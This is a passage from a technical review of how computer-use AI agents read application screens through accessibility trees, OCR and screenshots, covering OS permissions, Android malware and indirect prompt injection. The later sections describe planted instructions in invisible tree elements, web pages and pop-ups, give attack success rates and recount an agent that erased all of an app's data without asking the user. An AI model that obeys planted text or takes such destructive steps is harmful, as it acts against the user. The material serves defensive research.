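- They use the tree where it is good enough, fall back on OCR where it is not, and work from raw pixels as a last resort.
- They ignore the application's own tree and build a new one from the screenshot.

### Adding detected controls to the tree

UFO², the Windows agent from Microsoft that batches its actions, uses the first method. Before adding vision, Zhang and colleagues reviewed every task failed by a simpler version, which used GPT-4o and got its list of controls only from UI Automation. On Windows Agent Arena, that version failed 118 of the 154 tasks, and more than 62% of those failures (about 74) happened because it could not detect a control it needed. Zhang and colleagues single out LibreOffice as a program with poor UI Automation support.

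The full version of UFO² builds its list in five steps:

1. It requests the tree and keeps the controls that are visible and enabled.
2. It sends a screenshot to OmniParser-v2, a program that detects interactive elements and returns a type, a box and a confidence score for each.
3. It compares each detected box with the tree elements, using intersection over union (IoU), the area where two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover together. If the IoU with any tree element is above 10%, it drops the detected box as a duplicate.
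4. It wraps each remaining box in an object that the rest of the program can treat like a UI Automation element.
5. It marks all the controls on the screenshot and gives the result to the language model.

A control added in step 4 has no provider, so the agent has to click it with synthetic input. The extra detection takes about one second per step. Zhang and colleagues ran OmniParser on a separate machine with an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, so an ordinary office computer would probably take longer.

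The next comparison covers three sources of controls: UI Automation alone, OmniParser alone, and the two combined. In the following table, "recovered" is the share of the original detection failures that became successes. The task counts are calculated from the percentages.

| Source of controls | Model | Windows Agent Arena: success | Recovered | OSWorld-W: success | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
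| UI Automation | GPT-4o | 23.4% (36 tasks) | – | 22.4% (11 tasks) | – |
| OmniParser-v2 | GPT-4o | 26.6% (41) | 7.0% | 14.3% (7) | 0% |
| Combined | GPT-4o | 26.6% (41) | 9.9% | 22.4% (11) | 12.5% |
| UI Automation | o1 | 25.3% (39) | – | 24.5% (12) | – |
| OmniParser-v2 | o1 | 20.8% (32) | 7.0% | 14.3% (7) | 0% |
| Combined | o1 | 27.9% (43) | 9.9% | 28.6% (14) | 25.0% |

In Zhang and colleagues' table, the combined method outperforms each source alone only with o1, although they write that it does so consistently. With GPT-4o, it ties with OmniParser on Windows Agent Arena and with UI Automation on OSWorld-W. It solves between zero and five more tasks than UI Automation alone. It never does worse than the better single source, which is useful when a developer cannot tell in advance which source will suit an application.

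On Windows Agent Arena, the combined method recovered only 9.9% of the detection failures, or about seven tasks. With GPT-4o, the total number of solved tasks rose by only five, so the agent probably also failed a couple of tasks that it had solved before. Even after detecting a button, the agent may still choose the wrong one or make a mistake later in the task. On the benchmark's office tasks, which use LibreOffice, success rose from 2.3% with the simpler version to 4.7% with the full one, which fits two solved tasks out of 43 instead of one.

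On OSWorld-W, part of UI Automation's apparent advantage over OmniParser may come from direct calls to functions in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. The UI Automation rows match the results that Zhang and colleagues report elsewhere for an agent that could also call those functions. Without them, each model succeeded on only 16.3% of the tasks.

The language model also receives a screenshot, whichever source supplies the controls, so the table compares ways of listing controls for a model that already has an image of the window. It does not show how well an agent would perform without vision.

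### When two boxes show the same control

In UFO²'s tests, the duplicate rule removed 27.9% of OmniParser's detections on one set of tasks and 56.7% on the other. Some of these may have been separate controls. Take an icon of 24 by 24 pixels inside a tree element of 100 by 40 pixels. The overlap is the whole icon, or 576 square pixels, and the two boxes together cover 4,000:

*IoU = 576 ÷ 4,000 = 14.4%*

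This is above 10%, so UFO² drops the icon. This is correct if the tree element is a Delete button that shows a bin next to the word "Delete". But if the tree element is a row in a list, and the bin is a separate Delete button that the developer left out of the tree, the agent loses its only entry for that button.

In a row 200 pixels wide, the same icon has an IoU of 7.2% and stays on the list. An icon on a button 200 pixels wide would stay too, and the model would receive the same button twice. No threshold can separate these cases, because IoU depends only on the sizes and positions of the boxes. A program could use the tree element's role to drop an icon inside a button and keep one inside a row or group, but this would fail whenever the developer had assigned the wrong role.

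*ScaleCUA*, which collected screens to train agents, reports that some built-in Mac programs draw controls in private layers that have no accessibility tree. In System Settings, for example, the tree omitted the controls in the right-hand pane, where the user changes most settings. *ScaleCUA* runs OmniParser on each screenshot and uses overlap in the opposite way, keeping a tree element if its IoU with any detected box is above 15%. A match is evidence that the element is on the screen, so the rule also helps to remove invisible leftovers. The row in the example above, with an IoU of 14.4%, would fall just short and would need to match some other box to be kept.

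A rule that only confirms elements already in the tree cannot supply the settings missing from it. The *ScaleCUA* team reports that combining the tree with OmniParser did recover them, so its program presumably also accepts some boxes that only OmniParser found. For iPhones and iPads, where Apple restricts access to layout information, the team used OmniParser alone. The team found considerable noise in both the system metadata and the detected boxes, and asked experts to record some of the data by hand.

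### Falling back from the tree to text and pixels

*Tactile* describes a set of tools that existing agents can call, mainly on macOS. Its program collects tree elements and, if the agent asks for them, lines of text from OCR and regions of the screenshot. It prefers them in that order:

1. If the tree contains the control and the control supports a suitable action, the program requests that action.
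2. If visible text is the best clue, the program finds the text with OCR and clicks its centre.
3. If neither works, as with a canvas or a button that shows only an icon, the model chooses a point on the screenshot.

The program can also combine information from different sources. If OCR reads "Send" on a button that has no useful label in the tree, the program can add the word to the button's entry, and the agent can still press the button through the API. A line of text inside a canvas becomes a separate entry that the agent can only click. Each entry records its source, so a developer investigating a wrong click can see whether the error came from the tree, the OCR or the model.

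One application may need all three levels. In the video editor CapCut, menus, dialogs and export controls are in the accessibility tree, but the timeline and clip-trimming handles have to be operated visually. In the messaging program WeChat, the navigation is partly in the tree, but reading the chat history often requires OCR.

OCR cannot identify the unlabelled microphone button, because the button shows no text. According to *Tactile*, OCR also fails on low-contrast text, animations, unusual fonts and unsupported languages. It can mistake an icon for text. In tests by Muryn and colleagues, Apple's text recognition read the Bluetooth symbol as an asterisk.

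*Tactile* reports results for OpenAI's Codex on macOSWorld, a collection of Mac tasks, with a limit of 100 steps. The last column gives task counts that fit the percentages:

| Tasks | Codex alone | Codex with Tactile | Probable number solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 41.1% | 50.0% | 62 → 75 |
| Good metadata for the key controls | 45.2% | 55.3% | 52 → 63 |
| Missing or unreliable metadata | 27.8% | 33.3% | 10 → 12 |

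Most of the gain comes from tasks with good metadata. On the tasks where OCR and vision should matter most, the gain is probably two out of 36, which could easily be chance. *Tactile* does not state whether Codex, when run alone, read the tree, a screenshot or both. The improvement might come from the tree, from more accurate coordinates, or from the check that the tools encourage after each action.

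A second test covered 96 tasks and four agents. The success rate rose from 38.5% to 50.0% for Codex, from 33.3% to 43.8% for Claude Code, and from 33.3% to 40.6% for the open-source agent OpenCode. Goose, another open-source agent, improved only from 41.7% to 43.8%, and did not improve on tasks with poor metadata.

These figures are upper bounds. Each agent attempted every task three times: without the tools, with the tools available, and with explicit instructions to use them. The higher score counts a task as solved if any of the three attempts succeeded. Because this includes the attempt without the tools, the score cannot fall below the baseline, and even useless tools would probably raise it. For example, an agent that solves a task half the time would solve it at least once in three independent attempts 87.5% of the time.

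### Apple's Screen Recognition

The third method, building a tree from the screenshot alone, began as a way to help screen-reader users. In an early form, the OutSpoken screen reader for Windows 3.1 let users label an icon and then recognised that icon from its pixels. *Screen Recognition*, by Zhang and colleagues at Apple, automated the whole process for iPhone apps and passed the results to VoiceOver.

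The researchers trained an object detector on the labelled iPhone screens described earlier. It had to run on the phone, so they ruled out one of the more accurate designs, which took more than a second per screen and over 120 MB of memory. The final detector took about 10 milliseconds on an iPhone 11 and used 20 MB.

The evaluation used average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the elements of one type with fewer false detections. A detection counted as correct if its IoU with the real element was above 0.5. The mean over 13 types was 71.3%, but scores varied widely. Text scored 87.5% and switches about 91%, while ticked check boxes scored 27.4% because the detector often mistook them for icons. The mean rose to 75.4% when the centre of the detected box only had to fall inside the real element. This measure is also better for automation, since a simulated tap normally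 goes to the centre.

A set of boxes is not yet enough for a screen reader, so the Apple team added several steps:

- OCR supplies text that the detector missed and reads the text inside the boxes.
- An icon classifier names 38 common icons, and another model describes pictures.
- Colour rules work out which tab is selected. The selected tab usually has a different tint from the others. These rules gave the correct state on 90.5% of the screens where the detector found tabs.
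- A further model estimates whether an icon responds to taps.
- Rules based on type, size and position group related elements, such as an icon and the text below it.

Without the developer's metadata, a program has to estimate which icons are tappable. Blind users told the team that a false "button" label confused them more than a missing one, because nothing happened when they activated the icon. The team therefore set the model so that 90% of the icons it classed as tappable were in fact tappable. At that setting, it found 73.6% of the tappable icons. An automation program might work better with a setting that finds more tappable icons but makes more false matches, since it can try an icon and check the result, provided that a wrong tap does no harm.

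Nine screen-reader users tried the system on apps they chose and could use some that had been inaccessible. The team left detecting whether a control is enabled or disabled for later work, though an accessibility tree normally includes this information.

### Rebuilding a Mac tree from a screenshot

Muryn and colleagues applied the same idea to the Mac in Screen2AX after finding that at most about a third of Mac applications had full metadata. They also wanted a hierarchy, which OmniParser does not produce. They collected 1,127 screenshots from 112 applications with their accessibility trees, corrected the trees by hand, and trained their models on this data.

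Screen2AX processes a screenshot in this order:

1. An object detector finds buttons, links, images, text areas and disclosure triangles (the small arrows that open and close a section). It covers only these five types, because most of the 52 roles in the data were rare.
2. Apple's text recognition reads all visible text.
3. Each button that shows text gets that text as its label. About three-quarters of the buttons in the training data did.
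4. For a button with only an icon, a captioning model called BLIP writes a description.
5. A second object detector finds groups, such as toolbars and side panels, and the program arranges the elements inside them as a tree.

Each step adds errors. When only position counted, 65.4% of the detected boxes matched a real element. When the type also had to be right, the detector found 43.4% of the elements, and 49.1% of its detections were correct. It found 57.5% of the buttons but only 16.2% of the text areas, so an agent that relied on it to fill in a form would often be unable to find the text area it needed.

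GPT-4, acting as a judge, accepted 76% of the captions, compared with 44% of OmniParser's. The wrong captions could still mislead an agent badly. BLIP described a "share" icon as "go to home page" and a "data storage" icon as "go to the previous". Muryn and colleagues had trained it mostly on icons from phone apps, and some desktop icons rarely appear on phones. A wrong caption is worse than an empty label because nothing marks it as a guess. In one test, an agent that had to add a marker to a map chose the wrong button because BLIP had described the right one as "go to next".

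Muryn and colleagues report an F1 score of 77% for the links between parents and children in the finished trees. F1 combines the share of real items found with the share of reported items that are correct. The score was only 31% for the leaves, the individual controls at the ends of the branches. The lower score matters more for automation because the leaves are what an agent presses.

They then tested whether the trees helped an agent. GPT-4 received a text description of a window, without the screenshot, and a short command such as "open cleanup". It had to name the element to click, and the answer was correct if the centre of that element lay inside the right control:

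| Description given to GPT-4 | Correct clicks |
|---|---|
| Built-in macOS tree | 16.9% |
| OmniParser V2 | 28.0% |
| Screen2AX, flat list | 30.7% |
| Screen2AX, full tree | 33.7% |

The rebuilt tree doubled the success rate of the built-in one. (The abstract gives 2.2 times, but these figures give 2.0.) The flat list accounted for most of the gain, and the hierarchy added three percentage points. Even the best version chose the wrong element about two times in three, on tasks that needed a single click.

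The comparison also favours the screenshot methods because it tests only how well an agent chooses an element. A rebuilt tree has no provider behind it, so the agent cannot request a semantic action, read text beyond the visible part of a text box or subscribe to events. It has to use a synthetic click for every press, and the program has to rebuild the tree after each change. Each rebuild takes about 0.8 seconds even without the captions, and Muryn and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too long for real-time use.

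### What current agents read

Products from late 2026 use different sources. Codex reads the accessibility tree, Claude Code uses screenshots and Copilot uses both, as described in the first section.

Benchmarks also differ in what they give agents. *DSAgentBench* (2026), a set of data-science tasks on a Linux desktop, provides both a screenshot and the accessibility tree in its main experiments, which it describes as more precise than a screenshot alone. *HealthAdminBench* (2026), which tests agents on hospital administration, provides either a screenshot or a list of elements derived from the tree. Each listed element has a stable identifier, which real medical-record systems usually do not expose, so an agent that does well with the list might struggle with the tree of a real system.

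Shen and colleagues used only screenshots for their OS-Omni results, because every system can supply one. They also point to a general move towards agents that work from vision. Their November 2026 results include three leading models, with 48 tasks on each system:

| System | Human | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6-Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | 78.4% | 62.5% | 66.7% | 58.3% |
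| macOS | 79.8% | 54.2% | 50.0% | 39.6% |
| Android | 72.6% | 81.3% | 77.1% | 66.7% |
| Linux | 74.6% | 85.4% | 89.6% | 95.8% |

The tasks are long. People needed an average of about 68 steps for each, and the agents could take up to 300.

### Does strong vision make the tree unnecessary?

The Linux and Android results are good evidence that it may. Without an accessibility tree, all three models beat the human participants on Linux, and two of them did on Android. The older tests in this section used models that were poor at locating things in an image. When GPT-4 gave coordinates from a screenshot of a Mac system application, it hit the right element only 6.9% of the time. Adding a list of visually detected elements raised this to as much as 36.6%. Much of the list's value came from its coordinates, which newer models can often work out themselves.

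Slowness is another argument against using the tree. Lin and colleagues, as summarised by Ramineni and colleagues, object that reading it adds a delay to every step of a long task. The delay varies widely. *Tactile* took between 0.24 and 0.85 seconds to read the tree of a Zoom window with hundreds of elements, which is short compared with a typical model call. The much longer delays measured on Linux would be a better reason to use screenshots.

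On the other side are the Windows and macOS results. The best model trails people by about 12 percentage points on Windows and 26 on macOS. A tree might close part of that gap. Shen and colleagues sort the most frequent errors into four kinds:

- clicking a control next to the right one, or misreading a crowded window
- losing information while moving between applications
- leaving work unsaved or in the wrong format
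- mishandling dialogs, slow loading or confirmation steps

Exact positions and text from an accessibility tree could prevent many errors of the first kind, and events could help with errors of the last kind. Better metadata would do little to help an agent that forgets to save a file. Shen and colleagues do not attribute the Mac gap to any one kind of error, so the gap is not evidence that the agents needed a tree.

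Working only from pixels has limits, however accurately a model interprets the screen. Screenshots omit some information, such as which actions a control supports and, often, which control will receive the next keystroke. The agent also has to use the mouse and keyboard, with the risks described earlier when a dialog closes or the user is typing.

Screenshots and accessibility trees also tend to fail in different ways, which is the best reason to combine them. In the flight-booking test by Takeshita and colleagues, the agent with a screenshot recognised the privacy dialog that the agent with the flattened tree ignored, but it clicked in the wrong place. A program with both could use the screenshot to detect that the dialog was in front and the tree to locate its button.

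Measuring the benefit would require testing the same current model on the same tasks with a screenshot, with a tree and with both, which OS-Omni's software already supports. The rest of the agent would have to stay the same, because other changes can produce gains of a similar size. For example, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft placed Operator, an OpenAI agent that works from screenshots, inside UFO², and its success rate on Windows Agent Arena rose from 20.8% to 26.0%, or by eight tasks. Operator still received only screenshots, but UFO² had split each task into smaller ones, added tips and cropped the screenshot to a single window.

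## Permissions, malware and misleading content

Windows, macOS and Android differ widely in which programs they allow to read the accessibility tree. None of them checks whether the text in the tree is true, even though an AI agent may act on it.

### Who may read the tree

Windows gives every running program an integrity level. Most programs run at the medium level, but those the user starts with "Run as administrator" run at the high level. Microsoft's *User Account Control* explains that Windows stops a program from sending messages to one with higher privileges but does not interfere between programs at the same level. Automation scripts and malware can therefore read and operate any ordinary window without asking the user.

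To reach windows at higher levels, a program needs a right called UIAccess. According to Microsoft's *Security Considerations for Assistive Technologies*, the developer has to request this right in the program's manifest (a list of settings built into the program) and sign the program with a certificate. The program also has to be in a protected folder, such as Program Files, and installing it there normally takes an administrator's approval. Microsoft explains that if the request alone were enough, all malware would include one. The malware could then wait until the user opened a command prompt with administrator rights and enter its own commands there.

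Even with UIAccess, a program started by a user who is not an administrator can't read programs that run as administrator. No matter who starts it, it can't reach windows at the system level, so with default settings an agent should not be able to press Yes when Windows asks for administrator rights. Microsoft reserves UIAccess for assistive technology. A company that wants to automate an administrative program can run its automation tool as administrator instead, but any mistaken action the tool takes will then also run with administrator rights.

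On macOS, the user must grant each program the Accessibility permission in System Settings. The permission can't be limited to particular applications, so a program that needs to read one accounting package can also read the user's email. A script started from Terminal uses Terminal's permission, so granting it for one script grants it to every other script started there.

On Android, the user has to turn on each accessibility service in Settings, where a warning describes what the service will be able to do. If the app came from outside a store, Android blocks this step until the user separately lifts the restriction.

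### Why Android malware seeks this access

Windows malware often has little need for the accessibility API, because a program running under the user's account can usually read the user's files without it. Android keeps each app's data separate. A malicious app normally can't open a banking app's files or press its buttons, but if it runs as an accessibility service, it can read the account balance from the screen and press "Transfer".

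*Android 17 Advanced Protection Locks Accessibility Services to Verified Accessibility Tools* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes how malware usually abuses Android's accessibility API. The malware first persuades the user, under some pretext, to turn on its accessibility service. It can then record keystrokes, draw a fake login screen over a real app, start transfers and grant itself further permissions. The malware can also stop the user from uninstalling it, according to *6 ways Advanced Protection on Android keeps you safe* (Lee, 2026). Lee, a product manager at Google, calls abuse of the accessibility service a primary route for fraud and scams.

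A legitimate tool for someone who can't use a touchscreen needs many of the same abilities as malware. When an accessibility service presses "Transfer", Android can't reliably tell whether the user wanted it to. Google has therefore mostly tried to control which apps get accessibility access and when users can grant it.

### Google's restrictions

In 2017, Google tried to limit Android's accessibility service to its original purpose of helping people with disabilities. *Google Reconsidering Accessibilty Crackdown for Android Apps* (Ramel, 2017) reports that Google planned to warn developers and remove their apps from its store after 30 days unless they explained how their use of the service met that purpose. Google put the plan on hold after hearing about other legitimate uses.

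Since November 2021, store apps that target Android 12 and use Android's accessibility service have needed a declaration and Google's approval. Google later added a barrier for apps from outside a store. Android also prevents users from turning on accessibility services during calls with unknown contacts (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android's strictest security mode gets a three-hour timeout*). This makes it harder for a scammer to talk a victim through the settings.

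The strictest limit, introduced in Android 17, restricts the accessibility service to verified apps in the Accessibility Tools category. It applies only to people who use Advanced Protection, an optional mode that turns on Android's strongest security settings together. The mode is mainly for people who expect targeted attacks, such as journalists and officials. Lee announced the restriction on 1 October 2026.

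Two months later, *New advanced security and scam protection features for Android* (Lee and Farafonova, 2026) announced several changes to the mode. Users can now pause it for three hours, and organisations can turn it on by policy for the phones they manage. Google also moved three features, including USB protection, into a group that users turn on individually. The accessibility limit is not among them, so the main switch still turns it on. Pausing the mode presumably lifts the limit, which would help people who occasionally need an automation tool, but scammers could also talk a victim into pausing it.

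### What the rules mean for AI agents

Most Android users do not have Advanced Protection on, so Google Play's rules affect more agents than it does. Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API* prohibits any use that lets an app "autonomously initiate, plan, and execute actions or decisions", which closely describes an AI agent. The policy update took effect on 28 January 2026, and Google presented it as a clarification of existing rules. Google says it is concerned that such an app could change settings without permission, get around Android's privacy controls, or act without the user's knowledge.

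A script that follows fixed rules written by a person is still allowed. Its developer has to explain inside the app what data the service collects and why, and get the user's agreement separately from any other consent.

Verified accessibility tools are exempt from the ban on autonomous actions if those actions serve their core purpose of helping people with disabilities. A general voice assistant does not qualify, even if it helps some people with motor impairments. Google also lists automation tools and password managers among the apps that are not accessibility tools. The rules combine as follows:

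| App | Google Play | Android 17 with Advanced Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Screen reader | Allowed | Allowed once verified |
| Automation tool with fixed rules | Allowed, with disclosure and consent | Blocked |
| General AI agent that plans its own steps | Prohibited | Blocked |
| AI agent made mainly for people with disabilities | Allowed once verified | Allowed once verified |

A company that turns on Advanced Protection for its employees' phones may block its own automation scripts, even though Google Play allows them. The developer of a general agent could distribute it outside Google Play, but users would have to lift the restriction on such apps, and Advanced Protection would still block the agent. The permission systems on Windows and macOS do not distinguish an agent from a script.

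### Data that an application withholds

Permission to read the tree does not guarantee access to everything on the screen. On all three systems, a standard password field normally returns dots or nothing in place of the password. This depends on the developer using the right kind of field, and every client can read a bank card's security code if it is in an ordinary text box. A password may also become readable when the user presses "Show password", because many applications reveal it by turning the field into an ordinary text box.

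A fake login screen gets around this protection because the user types the password directly into the malicious app.

Android developers can mark a view with the `accessibilityDataSensitive` flag, which, according to The Hacker News, can stop potentially malicious apps from reading the view or interacting with it. Services declared as accessibility tools still receive the view, so a blind customer can check a bank balance that an automation script cannot find. The script's developer may mistake the missing balance for an accidental fault in the metadata.

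On Windows and macOS, a developer can leave an account balance out of the accessibility tree, but this usually hides it from screen readers too. On Android, blocking screenshots is a separate setting that makes the window appear blank in a screenshot but leaves its text in the tree.

### Text that misleads the client

Applications can also supply false information. If a program gives its Buy button the accessibility label "Cancel", a script that clicks "Cancel" will make a purchase. Comparing the label with the visible text could reveal the mismatch.

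Language models add another risk because they can treat text in the accessibility tree as instructions. Much of that text comes from people other than the app's developer, such as sellers in a shopping app or strangers in a chat app. A screen reader reads this text aloud, and an ordinary script ignores it unless it matches a search. An agent puts it in the same prompt as the user's request, and the model may follow it. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

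*Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack* (Johnson, Pham and Le, 2025) demonstrates attacks on an agent that read web pages through their accessibility trees. Text planted in a page's HTML could make the agent give away login details or click on advertisements.

Text in the accessibility tree does not have to be visible on screen. An agent that discarded all invisible text to remove hidden instructions would also lose legitimate icon labels such as "Record voice message", which normally exist only in the tree.

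### Hidden instructions on Android phones

*Not an A11y* (Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents harmless tasks on real phones, such as summarising a grocery list. Planted text told each agent to open Settings, find the phone's build number and include it in the answer. An attack counted as successful only if the agent finished this extra task.

In one test, an app displayed ordinary text but also included an instruction in an element that appeared only in the accessibility tree. A person looking at the phone would not have seen the instruction. Other tests put instructions in places such as notifications and web pages.

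The team tested two agent programs, MobileRun and Mobile-Use, with two openly available models, Gemma 4 (31B) and Qwen 3.6 (35B). They ran each test five times per configuration. MobileRun had four configurations and Mobile-Use had one, so their totals differ. The counts below are calculated from the published rates:

| Location of the planted text | MobileRun, Gemma | MobileRun, Qwen | Mobile-Use, Gemma | Mobile-Use, Qwen |
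|---|---|---|---|---|
| Element invisible on screen | 19 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Web page | 19 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Note | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Contact details | 17 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Calendar event | 14 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Notification | 16 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Pop-up in the same app | 15 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
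| Pop-up from another app | 10 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| All | 80% | 49% | 75% | 15% |

Deivasigamani and colleagues report higher averages for MobileRun, 82% and 54%, but these include a ninth attack that did not involve the accessibility tree. That attack altered a guide that only MobileRun uses, and it succeeded every time.

Changing the model made a large difference. With Mobile-Use and Qwen, six of the eight kinds of attack never succeeded, though in two of these (the calendar event and the pop-up from another app) the agent sometimes took a step towards the planted goal. The invisible element and the web page still worked. The agent took at least one step towards the planted goal in four of the five runs with the invisible element, and completed the attack in two.

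Five runs per configuration are too few to estimate rates precisely. Settings pages left open by an earlier run may also have made some attacks easier. The build number is harmless, so a model might be more suspicious of an instruction to send money.

Larger commercial models seem harder to mislead. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models of the time. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack also had to leave no sign of itself in the agent's final answer, which made success harder.

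These rates are not directly comparable with the Android results because the competition covered other kinds of agent and its computer-use tasks relied on screenshots. A low success rate per attempt gives limited protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, 200 attempts would give a 63% chance that at least one worked.

### Does a screenshot protect the agent?

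In the MobileRun tests with the invisible element, the attack succeeded in 16 of 20 runs across both models, whether or not the agents received screenshots along with the tree. An agent with both could in principle notice that an instruction in the tree is missing from the screenshot, but nothing required these agents to compare the two.

Screenshots can even make an agent easier to mislead when the planted text is visible. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hijacking JARVIS*, put misleading text into both the screenshot and the element tree, in places that an outsider could control, such as a social media post. On a set of single-step tasks from commercial apps, these shares of the agents' actions followed the misleading text:

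| Model | Element tree only | Screenshot only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.2% | 42.3% | 44.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.3% | 52.6% | 61.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.3% | 21.8% | 23.2% |

All three models are now old, so the differences between the columns are more informative than the rates. Liu and colleagues suggest that models accept visual information too readily and that matching text in the tree then seems to confirm it. Comparing the visual information with the tree would not have helped, because the two agreed.

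In a separate test with complete tasks, a user asked an agent to delete one recipe from a cooking app. A planted message said the task could not be done. The agent concluded that the app was broken, opened the phone's settings and erased all the app's data, including every other recipe. It never asked the user for confirmation.

### Defences

Deivasigamani and colleagues recommend that agents record where each piece of text came from and check with the user before moving to an unrelated app. Checking with the user would probably have stopped most of their attacks, since an agent asked to summarise a grocery list, for example, has no reason to open Settings. They also suggest flagging text that is in the accessibility tree but missing from the screenshot. They have not tested these measures across their attacks. Flagging invisible text would also flag every correct label on an icon-only button,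 so a better rule might be to let agents use such text to identify a control but never to add a step to the task.

Other defences try to recognise an attack or warn the model about it. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested such defences against harmless-looking pop-ups. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded in about 92% of runs on average.

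A more dependable approach is to limit what the text can affect, even if it misleads the model. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose planning model normally sees only a placeholder for untrusted text. A separate model that cannot take actions can read the text and answer questions about it. This works well when the planning model can choose its steps without knowing the text's contents.

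If a user asks the agent to complete ten tasks listed in an email, the planner has to read the email. Kolluri and colleagues let the planner ask the user to approve the email once, which avoids ten separate approvals. On one set of tasks, their agent needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than an earlier system of the same kind.

Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, applies a similar principle to individual elements of a web page. Iqbal's system, INTACT, works as follows:

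1. It records which company's code created or changed each element.
2. It chooses the relevant part of the page and shows the model one element at a time, with the user's request and a list of earlier steps, but no text from other elements. The model decides whether the task requires an action on that element.
3. It performs the action only if the element supports it, and asks the user first if the element comes from a third party.

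An advertisement on a shopping page might contain a sentence telling agents to press the shop's Buy button. An ordinary agent processes the sentence together with the button and may press the button. INTACT gives the model the sentence only when the model is choosing an action for that sentence, which can't be pressed.

Iqbal planted one attack in each of 1,091 real web pages and compared INTACT with an ordinary planner that reads the whole page at once. Both used the same model, which had been told to behave like a compromised agent and follow planted instructions. The results therefore show how well each design contains an attack, and say little about how often a normal agent would be fooled:

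| Goal of the planted text | Pages | Attacks that got through, ordinary planner | Attacks that got through, INTACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the agent act on another element | 545 | 404 (74.1%) | 8 (1.5%) |
| Make the agent use the attacker's own element | 546 | 393 (72.0%) | 132 (24.2%) |
| All | 1,091 | 797 (73.1%) | 140 (12.8%) |

INTACT is weaker against the second kind of attack because the instruction and its target are the same element. A planted Continue button can look like the next step of a form when the model sees it alone. In all 140 cases, the system would at most have asked the user for consent, so the final protection is the user's refusal. On the same pages without attacks, INTACT would have asked for consent in only 112 tasks. More than half of those requests were for cookie and privacy dialogs, which many people accept without much thought.

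The isolation slows planning. INTACT averaged 55 model calls and 83 seconds per task, compared with one call and 2.5 seconds for the ordinary planner. Iqbal expects that running calls in parallel could remove most of the delay. Isolation also prevents the model from comparing elements, so it can't find the cheapest flight in a list. Iqbal estimates that isolation disrupted 3.7% of tasks. A model acting as judge rated 10.0% of INTACT's plans inappropriate, compared with 4.9% of the ordinary planner's, though many of the steps missing from INTACT's plans were in parts of the page it had not examined.

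The same method would be harder to use for desktop and phone applications, because it depends on knowing who wrote each element. INTACT gets this information by monitoring the scripts that build a web page. The accessibility trees of native applications usually don't include comparable information. Android identifies the app that a node belongs to, but in a chat app a stranger's message and the Send button belong to the same app. The agent's developer would have to work out which elements in each application can contain other people's text.
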